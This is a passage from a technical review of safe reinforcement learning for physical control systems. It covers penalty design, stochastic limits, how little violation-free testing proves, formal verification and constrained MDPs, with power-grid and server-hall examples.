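A penalty is *exact* if some finite weight gives the same solution as the constraint it replaces. The squared penalty described earlier is not exact, but a proportional one can be. If each degree above a temperature limit saves $c$ units and the penalty for exceeding the limit by $x$ degrees is $\lambda x$, the net gain is $(c-\lambda)x$. When $\lambda$ is greater than $c$, this is negative for every positive $x$, so the best temperature is the limit itself.

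*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this to policy training. It proves that a proportional penalty is exact if its weight is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. A multiplier measures the extra reward that a slightly looser limit would allow, and in the temperature example it is $c$. Squared penalties and logarithmic barriers, which rise steeply near a limit, need weights that go to infinity. The constraints in this proof cap expected cost, so even an exact penalty only caps the average.

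Engineers still use smooth penalties because the slope of a proportional penalty jumps from zero to $\lambda$ at the limit. Training algorithms follow slopes, and a sudden jump can make them unstable. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), for example, uses a squared penalty that standard optimisers can handle, but combines it with a multiplier that adapts during training.

A smooth penalty can also work with a finite weight if it isn't flat at the limit. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a function that rises in proportion to the excess above the limit and continues smoothly below it as

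$$\beta\,(e^{x/\beta}-1),\qquad x<0.$$

This is negative, so the policy receives a small bonus for keeping a margin. The bonus levels off at $\beta$, because a bonus that kept growing could make the policy too cautious to perform its task. In the temperature example, the best operating point is now $\beta\ln(\lambda/c)$ degrees below the limit. With $\beta=0.1$ and a weight ten times the saving, the margin is 0.23 °C.

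No finite penalty weight is large enough when the multiplier is infinite, which *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) notes may happen in critically dangerous states. The paper therefore uses the penalty only to train a network that proposes an imperfect initial action, which a second stage then corrects.

### Random disturbances can remove the threshold

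Massiani and colleagues expect their result to extend to plants with disturbances, provided there is a set of states in which some policy can avoid failure whatever the disturbance. This needs a further condition, as a small example shows. Suppose three server loads each add between 0 and 1 °C to a hall every hour, independently and with all values equally likely. The limit is 30 °C, so a set-point of 27 °C is always safe. Raising it by $x$ degrees, for $x$ up to 1, saves $x$ units of money an hour and breaks the limit with probability $x^3/6$. If each violation costs $\lambda$, the average hourly gain is

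$$x-\frac{\lambda x^3}{6},$$

which is largest at $x=\sqrt{2/\lambda}$. This is above zero for every finite $\lambda$, so the best policy always takes some risk. In a deterministic plant, leaving the viable states costs at least a fixed fraction of the penalty. Here, a small enough step over the line costs almost nothing on average.

A large enough penalty can still make the remaining risk tiny. With a penalty of 1,000, the best set-point is 0.045 °C too high, and the chance of a violation within a year is about 12%. With a penalty of a million, the chance falls to about 4 in a million, which most operators would accept for a server hall. But that policy is hard to find by trial and error, because it would break the limit only about once in two billion hours.

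Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, give a threshold for random plants by defining a safe policy as one with the lowest achievable probability of failure, which may be above zero. For tasks that eventually end, their penalty has size

$$(r_{\max}-r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{\kappa},$$

or the size of the worst ordinary reward if that is larger. Here $D$ is the longest average time that any policy takes to end the task, and $\kappa$ is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of failure. If rewards run from 0 to 1, $D$ is 100 steps and $\kappa$ is 0.01, the penalty must exceed 10,000. If the controller can vary a set-point continuously, two policies can differ in risk by as little as one likes. Then $\kappa$ is zero and the formula gives no finite threshold, in agreement with the server-hall example.

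Nangue Tasse and colleagues concede that $D$ and $\kappa$ are hard to estimate from experience because both depend on every possible policy. Their practical algorithm sets the penalty from the range of the learner's value estimates and uses $\kappa = 1$, its value in a deterministic task.

If disturbances have no upper bound, there may be no policy with zero risk. Massiani and colleagues recommend capping the risk then, and show that a penalty is a poor way to do it. In their example, a controller can stay put for no reward or take an action that earns 1 and then causes failure. The engineer will accept that action 10% of the time. With their discount factor of 0.1, a penalty below 10 makes it best to fail every time, and a penalty above 10 makes it best never to fail. At exactly 10, all choices score the same, so no penalty singles out the policy that fails 10% of the time.

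### What carries over to a trained network

The proofs compare exact long-run values, but a trained network only estimates them. The controller will still choose a safe action if the errors are small compared with the gap between safe and unsafe values. With $\gamma=0.99$, $H=10$ and rewards from 0 to 1, the threshold for $C$ in Thomas and colleagues' formula is about 0.1. If $C$ is set to 0.2, every safe action is worth at least 0 and every unsafe one at most −8.5, so the controller will choose a safe action if every estimate is within 4.2 of the true value. That margin is about 3.5% of the full range of values, which runs from −20 to 100.

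With $H=500$ and $C=200$, the estimates must be within about 16 of the truth, but the values now range from −20,000 to 100, so the permitted error is less than 0.1% of the range. The network must also be this accurate for every relevant state and action, including those that training never reached. Penalties with long delays therefore require the network to be much more precise, and Yoo and colleagues' tests showed that steep penalties make accurate fitting harder.

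Massiani and colleagues leave open whether their theorem holds for neural networks. The theorem depends on the values of viable states staying the same when the penalty rises. In a network, the same parameters determine the estimates for viable and unviable states, so a change meant for the unviable ones can distort the others.

The formula also requires the maximum number of steps between the last recoverable state and a violation, which engineers often don't know. If that number is 500 and the engineer assumes 10, the resulting $C$ is about 1,400 times too small. Thomas and colleagues tuned this horizon by trying 5 and 10 steps on simulated robots, and found that 10 worked slightly better. They also used a learned model of the plant, since the optimal values cannot be computed in practice without knowing how the plant responds. Their algorithm reduced violations in experiments but didn't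 eliminate them.

Some popular algorithms are designed to learn a different policy from the one in these proofs. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for randomness, which helps the learner explore. Its ideal policy gives every action some probability, which falls exponentially as the action's value drops. If an unsafe action were about 22,000 times less likely than the best one, a controller that acts once a second would still take it up to four times a day if the plant stayed close to the limit. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty exactly recovers the constrained solution with this bonus.

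They also prove that once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy's most likely action in each state matches that of the constrained policy. An engineer can therefore train with randomness and always use the most likely action afterwards. In their experiments, the randomness bonus also kept policies further from the limits, which helped them stay safe when their actions were disturbed more strongly than in training. The theory again assumes a deterministic plant and an exact optimum.

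### The dispute over fixed penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default when a deep-learning system has a non-negotiable requirement. They criticise one method, which adds a constant multiple of the constrained quantity to the training objective. Unlike a penalty on violations, this method keeps rewarding reductions in that quantity after the system has met its limit.

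The paper's main example is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ at or below a limit, here 0.5. Since $\cos x$ falls as $x$ rises, the answer is the largest permitted value, $x=\pi/6$. No weight $c$ gives this answer, because the weighted sum $\cos x+c\sin x$ is always lowest at an end of the range. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where $\sin x$ is twice the limit. If $c$ is above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is within the limit but $\cos x$ is at its largest.

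A penalty applied only to the excess solves this problem. The function $\cos x+c\max(0,\sin x-0.5)$ has its minimum at exactly $\pi/6$ once $c$ exceeds about 1.73. Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism, so their example doesn't contradict the proofs of exactness. The example also shows that when a problem is not convex, as is usually the case in training a neural network, the weight may have to be well above the Lagrange multiplier, which is 0.58 here.

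Their second argument is that the penalty weight is hard to tune. In one test, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest fell short and the six largest overshot. Training that automatically adjusted the weight reached the target with 15 of 20 settings.

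The third argument is about accountability, and it also applies to exact penalties. A regulator can check a stated voltage limit, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Halving a penalty weight may relax the limit in practice while looking like routine tuning. An operator could avoid this by testing every trained policy against the stated limit, whatever method produced it. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that constrained training, like penalties, can produce a system that meets a requirement on its training data but breaks it on new data.

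In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties*, Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues (2023) argue for penalties because constrained methods usually train an extra network to predict violations, which needs many unsafe experiences, and because constraints can stop a learner from exploring enough to do its task. Penalties also work with more kinds of learning algorithm. They also argue that penalties may leave the original best policy unchanged, but this is no advantage when that policy is unsafe, and they note that it doesn't apply to their navigation tasks.

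Their own penalty uses prior knowledge to reduce the number of violations needed for learning. For a wheeled robot, the engineer writes rules such as "do not drive forward when there is an obstacle close in front". When the robot enters a situation that a rule covers, the algorithm samples similar situations and runs them through the policy network. The penalty is the share of these samples in which the network would choose the forbidden action, so the robot can learn from them without colliding in each one. Estimating this share from 100 samples took about 0.05 seconds, and the result differed by 0.7% on average from a formal calculation that took over two and a half minutes.

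They then tested the trained policies in a simulated environment that the robots had not seen before.

| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| Flat penalty per collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| Penalty based on the rules | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| Constrained training | 2.5 | 18.2 |

Policies trained with the rule-based penalty reached three times as many goals as those from constrained training, at a slightly lower collision cost. The comparison is less informative about hard limits because Marchesini and colleagues set the cap for constrained training at the flat-penalty policy's average cost rather than at zero. None of the four methods eliminated collisions. Marchesini and colleagues write that it is unclear how to provide guarantees for model-free safe learning, including their own method, because neural networks depart from the theory behind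 the algorithms. They therefore used formal verification to check the trained policies against their rules.

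## Can testing show that a trained controller will keep its limits?

Testing can show that a trained controller breaks its limits. A long test without violations can also put an upper bound on how often the controller would break them, as long as conditions stay as they were in the test. For a hard limit, that bound has to be so low that a test on the real plant would take thousands of years. A simulator can cover the same operating time in minutes, but the result covers only the causes of violations that its builders included. Formal verification can prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a range, but it works best for small networks and plants with simple equations.

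### Early comparisons of penalties with built-in limits

In Tabas and Zhang's nine-bus experiment, the rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of their normal values. They penalized one controller in proportion to its total violation, using a weight they tuned by hand. The other controller had a final stage that allowed only safe actions.

In a later test, Tabas and Zhang ran both controllers from the same starting state with the same sequence of load changes. The penalised controller broke its limit again, while the constrained one kept the limit.

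This test is a single example trajectory, with no violation rate reported. It shows that a controller can finish training without violations and still violate its limits later. It doesn't establish how often the penalised controller fails, or whether a different penalty weight would have helped. The constrained controller's run without violations adds little to the existing proof that it keeps its limits. The simulated grid appears to follow the same linear equations as the proof, so the run mostly checks that the code is correct.

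Dalal and colleagues also compared their warning-zone penalties with a safety layer, a built-in limit that adjusts any action it predicts will lead too close to a boundary. They used two ball tasks and two spaceship tasks, with ten random seeds for each zone width, and ran an evaluation episode after every training episode. Some evaluations of the penalised controllers ended in a violation at every zone width, but none did for controllers with the safety layer.

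Those totals count violations throughout training, including those by controllers that had barely begun to learn. A penalised learner discovers the limits by breaking them, so its total was almost certain to be above zero. In the ball tasks, the total levelled off once the controllers had converged, which suggests the later controllers violated the limits much less often. The experiment is good evidence about safety during training but weaker evidence about the safety of a finished controller.

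The safety layer also had the advantage of earlier training data, which the penalised learners never received. Dalal and colleagues had fitted its predictions to 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task, and those episodes stopped early if they broke a limit. The comparison doesn't count these violations.

The researchers found that a good test score for the safety layer can be misleading. When they collected data by holding one random action for a whole episode, the layer's predictions became more accurate, but it became worse at preventing violations. They concluded that broad exploration during data collection mattered more than low prediction error.

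Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used a training algorithm from 2015, and Tabas and Zhang trained for only 20,000 steps, whereas recent grid benchmarks train for millions. A modern penalised controller may well do better.

### Recent tests on simulated grids

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested controllers on a simulated 14-bus grid after forcing a power line out of service. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps but ended early if the grid collapsed. The table gives averages over 20 episodes. A line loading above 1 means a line carried more than its thermal limit.

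| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions rejected per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned policy with a safety shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with a safety shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The learned policy performed much better without the outage, lasting 164 steps on average with a peak loading of 0.92. Its performance under ordinary conditions therefore gave little indication of how an outage would affect it.

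The shield simulates one step ahead and rejects any action that would overload a line. Even so, the average peak loading with the simpler policy was above the limit, probably because the shield replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, which doesn't relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. The two-level policy rarely needed the shield, so most of its advantage may have come from the policy itself. Malik doesn't report how that policy performed under stress without the shield.

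The preprint is weak evidence. It has a single author, its text still contains an instruction to insert missing charts, and it is inconsistent about when the outages occurred. It also reports average peaks instead of violation rates. On a larger grid without forced outages, the learned policy survived all 200 steps without a shield, and its peak loading of 0.88 was almost the same as the best shielded controller's.

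In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report violation rates on days held out from training and under deliberately harder conditions. In one task, a controller decides which of 54 generators to run on a 118-bus grid, in half-hour steps. They trained five controllers with each learning method and tested each on 50 simulated days. The table shows the percentage of steps in which a line was overloaded. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a widely used training algorithm.

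| Method | Cost, £ million a day | Ordinary days | Line ratings cut to 85% | Demand raised by 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, rewarded only for low cost | 1.58 | 35.5% | 49.3% | 41.2% |
| Cheapest generators first | 2.89 | 12.4% | 33.7% | 16.8% |
| PPO with adaptive penalties | 3.50 | 5.9% | 15.6% | 8.9% |
| All generators on | 4.34 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

The costs are for ordinary days. The first controller had no penalty for overloads, so its result doesn't show how well penalties work. Its overloads became more frequent during training as its costs fell, which is expected when the cheapest operation exceeds the limits. Adaptive penalties greatly reduced overloads, but they still occurred in about one step in 17. Keeping every generator on didn't prevent all overloads either, so some may have been unavoidable for any of these controllers.

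In another task, Pan and colleagues tested fixed penalties. Twelve learning controllers manage batteries, solar inverters and flexible loads on a 141-bus distribution network, where they must keep the voltage between 0.94 and 1.06 per unit. One set was trained with a voltage penalty of 4 and another with 8. The table gives the average number of half-hour steps per day, out of 48, with a violation.

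| Method | Ordinary days | Heavier demand | Narrower band, 0.96 to 1.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0.93 | 8.73 |
| Fixed voltage rule | 0 | 0.33 | 5.97 |
| Penalty of 4 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |
| Penalty of 8 | 0 | 0.23 | 4.91 |

The penalised controllers had no violations in 150 simulated ordinary days, but the network had none on those days even without control, so an engineer could learn nothing about the controllers from those tests. Under heavier demand, the controllers averaged about 7 minutes of violation a day. They still did better than the fixed rule, so the learning was useful.

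The easy conditions may also explain why doubling the penalty made no visible difference. If training days were as mild as the test days, the learners would rarely have incurred the penalty, whatever its size.

The tests didn't check the upper voltage limit. The highest voltage in any of them was 1.00 per unit, even after Pan and colleagues doubled the solar capacity. A controller with a serious fault in its response to high voltage, the condition behind the Iberian blackout, could have passed every test.

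Pan and colleagues' data-centre task shows the same problem. PPO with fixed penalties kept the server temperature, power supply and workload within their limits throughout the test, but every other method also stayed within the temperature limit, as did a baseline without any scheduling. They caution that good results on their benchmark don't guarantee safe operation of a real power system.

Other benchmarks measure different things. *RL2Grid* (2025) reports each controller's average grid survival rate. Plain PPO scored 0.74 on a 14-bus grid, but only 0.04 to 0.07 on three tasks with 36 or 118 buses. A grid can survive a brief overload, so a survival rate doesn't give the number of violations. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) counts violations in a generator-scheduling task, but during training rather than under unseen conditions. One algorithm's violations fell in fewer than 10 training epochs and then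 levelled off, but it still broke the limits on how fast generators may increase their output.

### How much a clean test proves

Suppose that each trial has the same probability $p$ of a violation and that the trials are independent. The probability of $n$ trials in a row without a violation is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

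If the true violation rate were higher than $3/n$, fewer than 5% of tests with $n$ independent trials would finish without a violation. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound, and the approximation is good when $n$ is above about 30. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test can't show that.

Small experiments can't rule out frequent failures. Malik's best controller survived all 20 stress episodes, but that result is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 14%. In Pan and colleagues' voltage task, five separately trained sets of controllers each ran for 30 days without a violation, for a total of 150 days. An operator would install only one set, and 30 days without a violation are compatible with violations on up to 9.5% of days.

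A year of operation without a violation is 8,760 hours, so the upper bound on the violation rate is 3 ÷ 8,760 per hour, or three a year. To show that a controller violates its limits less than once in 10 million hours, an engineer would need about 30 million hours without a violation, or 3,400 years.

If one violation occurs during the test and the engineer leaves the controller unchanged, the result is still useful. The bound rises from about $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so the same claim would need 47 million hours of testing.

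These figures matter because safety standards specify very low failure rates. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from one of the standard's annexes that shows how many hours of failure-free operation are needed to qualify existing software for each level. The annex is guidance, not a requirement. The last column below converts those hours into years for a single plant.

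| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million | 340 |
| 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million | 34,000 |
| 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion | 340,000 |

One failure in 10 million hours is the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The annex requires enough hours to demonstrate the lowest failure rate in a level's band, so 30 million hours without a failure qualify for level 2.

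A learning controller has to meet such figures only if the plant relies on it for safety. If an independent relay protects the plant, the relay has to meet them instead. Under the annex, 3,000 demands without a failure are enough for level 2 at 95% confidence if the function acts only on demand. An engineer can test a relay that many times on a bench, but can't reproduce 3,400 years of grid operation there.

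Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument for ordinary software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. They call a failure rate below $10^{-7}$ an hour "ultrareliability", which corresponds to levels 3 and 4 of the standard. Littlewood similarly concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that scientific evidence can support only fairly modest claims of reliability.

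Modest claims may be enough for a soft limit. An engineer can show that a server hall exceeds its recommended temperature less than once in 1,000 hours by running it for 3,000 hours, or about four months, without a violation.

Counting violations also discards information about how close the plant came to its limits. Suppose that over 1,000 hours the hourly peak temperature in a server hall averages 22 °C, with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and never exceeds the limit of 27 °C. The absence of violations shows only that fewer than about one hour in 333 would exceed the limit. But 27 °C is five standard deviations above the average, so if the peaks follow a normal distribution, only about one hour in 3.5 million would exceed it.

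That is a much stronger result from the same test, but its strength comes from the assumed distribution. The result holds only if the causes that move the temperature between 20 and 24 °C are the same ones that would push it past 27 °C. A chiller fault violates that assumption, and so does a network that behaves differently in a region the test never reached. Daniels and Tudor warn about such extrapolation, citing the financial models that underestimated the risk of extreme losses before 2008.

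### When the test hours are not independent

Ten thousand identical battery controllers running at once would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months, rather than the 3,400 years a single controller would need. But if all of them are connected to the same grid, they are exposed to the same changes in frequency. Their combined record then covers only four months of grid history and will probably not include a disturbance that occurs once in ten years. When that disturbance occurs, it may affect all 10,000 controllers together.

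Daniels and Tudor reject applying the usual statistics to most software because they doubt that the probability of success is the same on every run. They describe a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, then by the end of 28 February 2020 it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure. The formula would then give a failure rate below about one in 11,700 hours, even though the program would fail the next day.

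Daniels and Tudor attribute the opposing view to Ladkin and Littlewood, who hold that engineers can treat software failures as random events because a faulty program always fails on the same input, but no one can predict when that input will arrive. This reasonably describes a trained controller that faces changing loads and weather, provided that the test covers the same mix of conditions as later use. A cooling controller that runs from October to May without a violation hasn't been tested in summer conditions. The mix also changes over the years as operators add solar plants, replace servers or reconnect lines.

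The controller has to stay the same too. Daniels and Tudor note that any software change restarts the count unless the engineer can justify keeping the earlier data. Retraining changes many of a network's parameters at once, which makes keeping that data hard to justify. A controller that keeps learning while in use would never accumulate a record for any one version.

Engineers could instead try to predict reliability from the trend as they find and repair faults. Butler and Finelli tested this idea with data from an earlier experiment, in which the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these figures and extended it. To meet the one-in-a-billion target for a system that receives 10 inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take 340,000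 years. The trend would be even less reliable for a neural network, because retraining to correct one violation can create another elsewhere.

### What faster simulation can and cannot add

Butler and Finelli accepted that accelerated testing could work for slow systems. If a system receives $K$ inputs an hour, each taking $R$ hours to test, and may fail with probability $P$ in a mission of $t$ hours, the expected test time is

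$$D\approx\frac{RKt}{P}.$$

If each input takes 0.1 seconds to test and the target is the same one in a billion, a system that receives one input an hour would need about 32 years of testing, and one that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years. They doubted that a low input rate would help in practice, because slow systems usually need more computation for each input.

Modern simulators have removed much of that obstacle. Pan and colleagues ran 4,096 copies of their 141-bus network in parallel on one graphics processor and simulated about 414,500 half-hour steps a second. At that speed, simulating 30 million hours takes about two and a half minutes, and simulating the 3 billion hours for level 4 takes about four hours.

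The test is then limited by the variety of its days rather than the number of simulated hours. In the generator-scheduling task, the ordinary test days come from British data for January to March 2026, a total of 90 days, or 2,160 hours. A test of 30 million hours would repeat each day nearly 14,000 times. If nothing else in the simulation varied, the repeats would add no information. An engineer can add variety by generating artificial days, but the test then measures how often the controller fails in the artificial weather and demand.

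Simulation can't reveal a cause of failure that the simulator leaves out. In the Iberian blackout, some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules specified. A simulator built from those rules would have kept the plants connected at those voltages, however long it ran. The 3/$n$ bound applies only to the simulated system, so the engineer needs separate evidence that the real one behaves the same way.

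Simulation is very useful for causes that engineers do know about, because they can make rare events happen on purpose. Suppose that a chiller fails in one hour in 10,000. The engineer can simulate 1,000 hours that all contain a failure. If the hall exceeds its limit in 20 of them, the estimated violation rate from chiller failures is

$$\frac{20}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=2\times10^{-6}\text{ per hour}.$$

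Ordinary simulation would need 10 million hours to produce 20 such violations. The shorter test is just as informative if the failure rate is right and the simulated failures resemble real ones.

A program can also search for the worst disturbance instead of drawing disturbances at random. In Tabas and Zhang's training, the three loads had almost no chance of all staying near their maximum for half a second, but an engineer can put that sequence into a simulator directly. Finding a violation shows that the controller is unsafe in the simulated plant, but a search that finds none may have missed a worse sequence.

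### Verifying the network itself

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof. The engineer specifies a range of inputs and a condition on the output, and a program tries to prove that the network meets the condition for every input in the range. The basic method works forward through the network, calculating the smallest and largest values each unit can take.

Consider a tiny controller with input $x$ between 0 and 2 and output

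$$u=\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1).$$

The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $u$ must lie between −1 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose, since $u$ always stays between 0 and 1. The method treats the two terms as if they varied independently, although both depend on the same $x$.

Splitting the range at $x=1$ gives the exact answer. Below 1, the second term is zero and $u=x$. Above 1, both terms are nonzero and $u=x-(x-1)=1$. Verification programs use such splits because the network is linear within each piece.

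However, each extra unit can double the number of pieces. The penalised network in Tabas and Zhang's experiment has 512 hidden units, which allow up to $2^{512}$, or about $10^{154}$, combinations of active and inactive units. Most of these can't occur, and programs can rule out large groups of them together. But in the worst case, the computation needed by known exact methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Faster methods use looser bounds, so they may fail to prove a condition that is true.

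A proof about the network's output doesn't by itself show that the plant will stay within its limits. Marchesini and colleagues, for instance, formally checked rules about the output, such as not driving a robot forward when an obstacle is close in front. A grid frequency limit applies to the plant's state after the action and the disturbance have taken effect, so the engineer also needs equations for the plant.

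For a linear plant such as Tabas and Zhang's model, an engineer can check whether a trained controller will keep its limits. The engineer chooses a set of states inside the limits. Within each piece of the network, the next state is a linear function of the present state and the disturbance, so standard optimisation can find its most extreme values. If the next state stays in the set for every starting state in it and every allowed disturbance, the same is true at each later step, so a plant that starts in the set never leaves it. This check would provide a guarantee for the modelled plant even if the controller was trained only with penalties, which provide no guarantee themselves.

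When the check fails, it can return a state and disturbance that take the plant out of the set. The engineer can then retrain the controller on similar cases, try another set or reject the controller. Retraining is not guaranteed to produce a network that passes.

Larger systems are much harder to verify this way. The controller in Pan and colleagues' generator-scheduling task receives 410 inputs and produces 108 outputs, and the simulator solves an optimisation problem at each step to determine the power flows. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification of life-critical computer systems is practical only when engineers design them with verification in mind. Before training a learning controller, engineers would therefore need to choose a small network and a plant model simple enough to analyse.

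## Is it enough to cap the average amount of violation?

A cap on the average amount of violation is enough when the limit is itself an average, such as the minutes a year that European grids may spend outside the ordinary frequency band, but not when the limit must hold at every instant. One long violation can average out over many days without any. A cap of zero would rule out such violations in theory, but the usual algorithms need the safest policy to average less violation than the cap allows, which is impossible when the cap is zero. In simulations, controllers trained with a cap of zero still broke their limits, and in some tasks they did so in a third or more of their runs.

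### Two scores instead of one

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. The engineer no longer subtracts violations from the reward but keeps a separate score for them. Each step has a cost $c_t\ge 0$, such as the amount by which the plant exceeds a limit. A policy $\pi$ then has an expected discounted reward $J(\pi)$ and an expected discounted cost $J_C(\pi)$, and the task is

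$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

The cap $d$ has the same units as the violation, so an engineer can choose it without working out how much reward a violation is worth.

Averages also make the mathematics easy. Let $x(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Expected reward is proportional to $\sum x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ and expected cost to $\sum x(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Both are linear in $x$, so a linear programme finds the best policy exactly if the plant is small and its transition probabilities are known. A model-free learner doesn't have those probabilities, so it has to search by trial and error.

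The best policy under a cap on average cost may have to choose at random. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with a cap of 0.5 and a choice between a rewarding action and a safe one. The best policy takes each action half the time, so its average cost is exactly 0.5. A run with the rewarding action can cost more than 0.5, but the constraint allows it because other runs cost less.

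### The Lagrangian method

Most algorithms for this problem adjust a penalty weight during training. They combine the two scores into one function, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,[\,J_C(\pi)-d\,].$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the present policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Keep $\lambda$ fixed and improve the policy for the combined reward $r-\lambda c$, using any ordinary learning algorithm.
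3. Compare the measured average cost with the cap and update the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\bigr).$$

Suppose the cap is 1 minute of violation a day, $\eta$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2. If the policy averages 5 minutes a day, $\lambda$ rises to 2.4. If the next policy averages half a minute, $\lambda$ falls to 2.35. Taking the maximum with zero keeps $\lambda$ from becoming negative, which would reward violations.

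To see why the rule makes sense, let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ that any policy can reach. A policy that meets the cap has $J_C-d\le 0$, so its $L$ is at least its reward, and $g(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best reward available under the cap. The slope of $g$ is $d-J_C$, so the update moves $\lambda$ downhill towards the lowest such bound. Under standard conditions, the lowest bound for a constrained Markov decision process equals the best reward available under the cap.

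The Lagrange multiplier always lags behind the policy. While the multiplier is small, the policy breaks the cap. The multiplier keeps growing until the policy complies, and by then it may be large enough to make the policy overcautious. Belouadah and colleagues describe the resulting oscillation, and their algorithm adds an immediate correction whenever the cost is above the cap. Su and colleagues report that the Lagrangian method is still the most common safe-learning approach in power systems, because it handles many kinds of constraint.

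### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, doesn't build up a penalty from past violations. It solves a small constrained problem at every update. From the present policy $\pi_k$, it looks for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,\quad \bar D(\pi_k,\pi)\le\delta.$$

Here $\bar D$ measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's, on average over the states the old policy visits. The policies within distance $\delta$ of the old policy form the *trust region*.

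The algorithm can't measure the cost of a policy that it hasn't run, so it uses a prediction:

$$J_C(\pi)\approx J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_C(s,a)\right].$$

$A_C(s,a)$ is the extra long-run cost of taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following the old policy, compared with following the old policy throughout. The average is over states the old policy visited and actions the new one would choose. The prediction gets less accurate as the two policies diverge, so the trust region has to be small.

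If no policy in the trust region meets the cap, CPO switches to a recovery step, which ignores reward and cuts the predicted cost as much as possible. The Lagrangian method would let the policy keep violating the cap until the multiplier had grown. CPO responds faster but needs more computation per update, and Su and colleagues consider it poorly suited to large problems.

Sources disagree about what CPO and its relatives guarantee. Su and colleagues class CPO as a projection method and write that such methods guarantee strict constraint satisfaction at each step if the feasible region is estimated accurately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues write that trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The second view seems right for a trained network, because its costs are only estimates. Even a perfect update would only keep $J_C$, an average,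 at or below $d$.

### How an average hides a violation

Suppose the cap is an average of one minute of violation a day. One policy has no violation for 99 days and then 100 minutes on the 100th. Another has one minute every day. Both average one minute a day, so the algorithm treats them as equally safe. In a server hall, an operator might accept a minute of slight overheating a day, and perhaps even the 100 minutes. On a grid, protective relays can disconnect equipment within seconds, so the 100-minute violation would probably cause a blackout within its first minute.

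Discounting makes the average even less informative. Later violations count for less, so a policy can break its limits late in a run and still meet the cap.

The voltage controller in Su and colleagues' review shows how a cost can average over equipment as well as time. Its cost at each step is

$$\sum_i \max\bigl(|v_i-1|-0.05,\;0\bigr),$$

where $v_i$ is the voltage at bus $i$ in per-unit terms. If 20 buses sit at 1.055, each is 0.005 outside the band and the total is 0.1. One bus at 1.15, with all the others inside the band, also gives 0.1. On a 400-kilovolt base, the first case is 422 kilovolts, within the 435 that Spanish rules allowed. The second is 460 kilovolts, well above the voltage at which Spanish generators had to stay connected.

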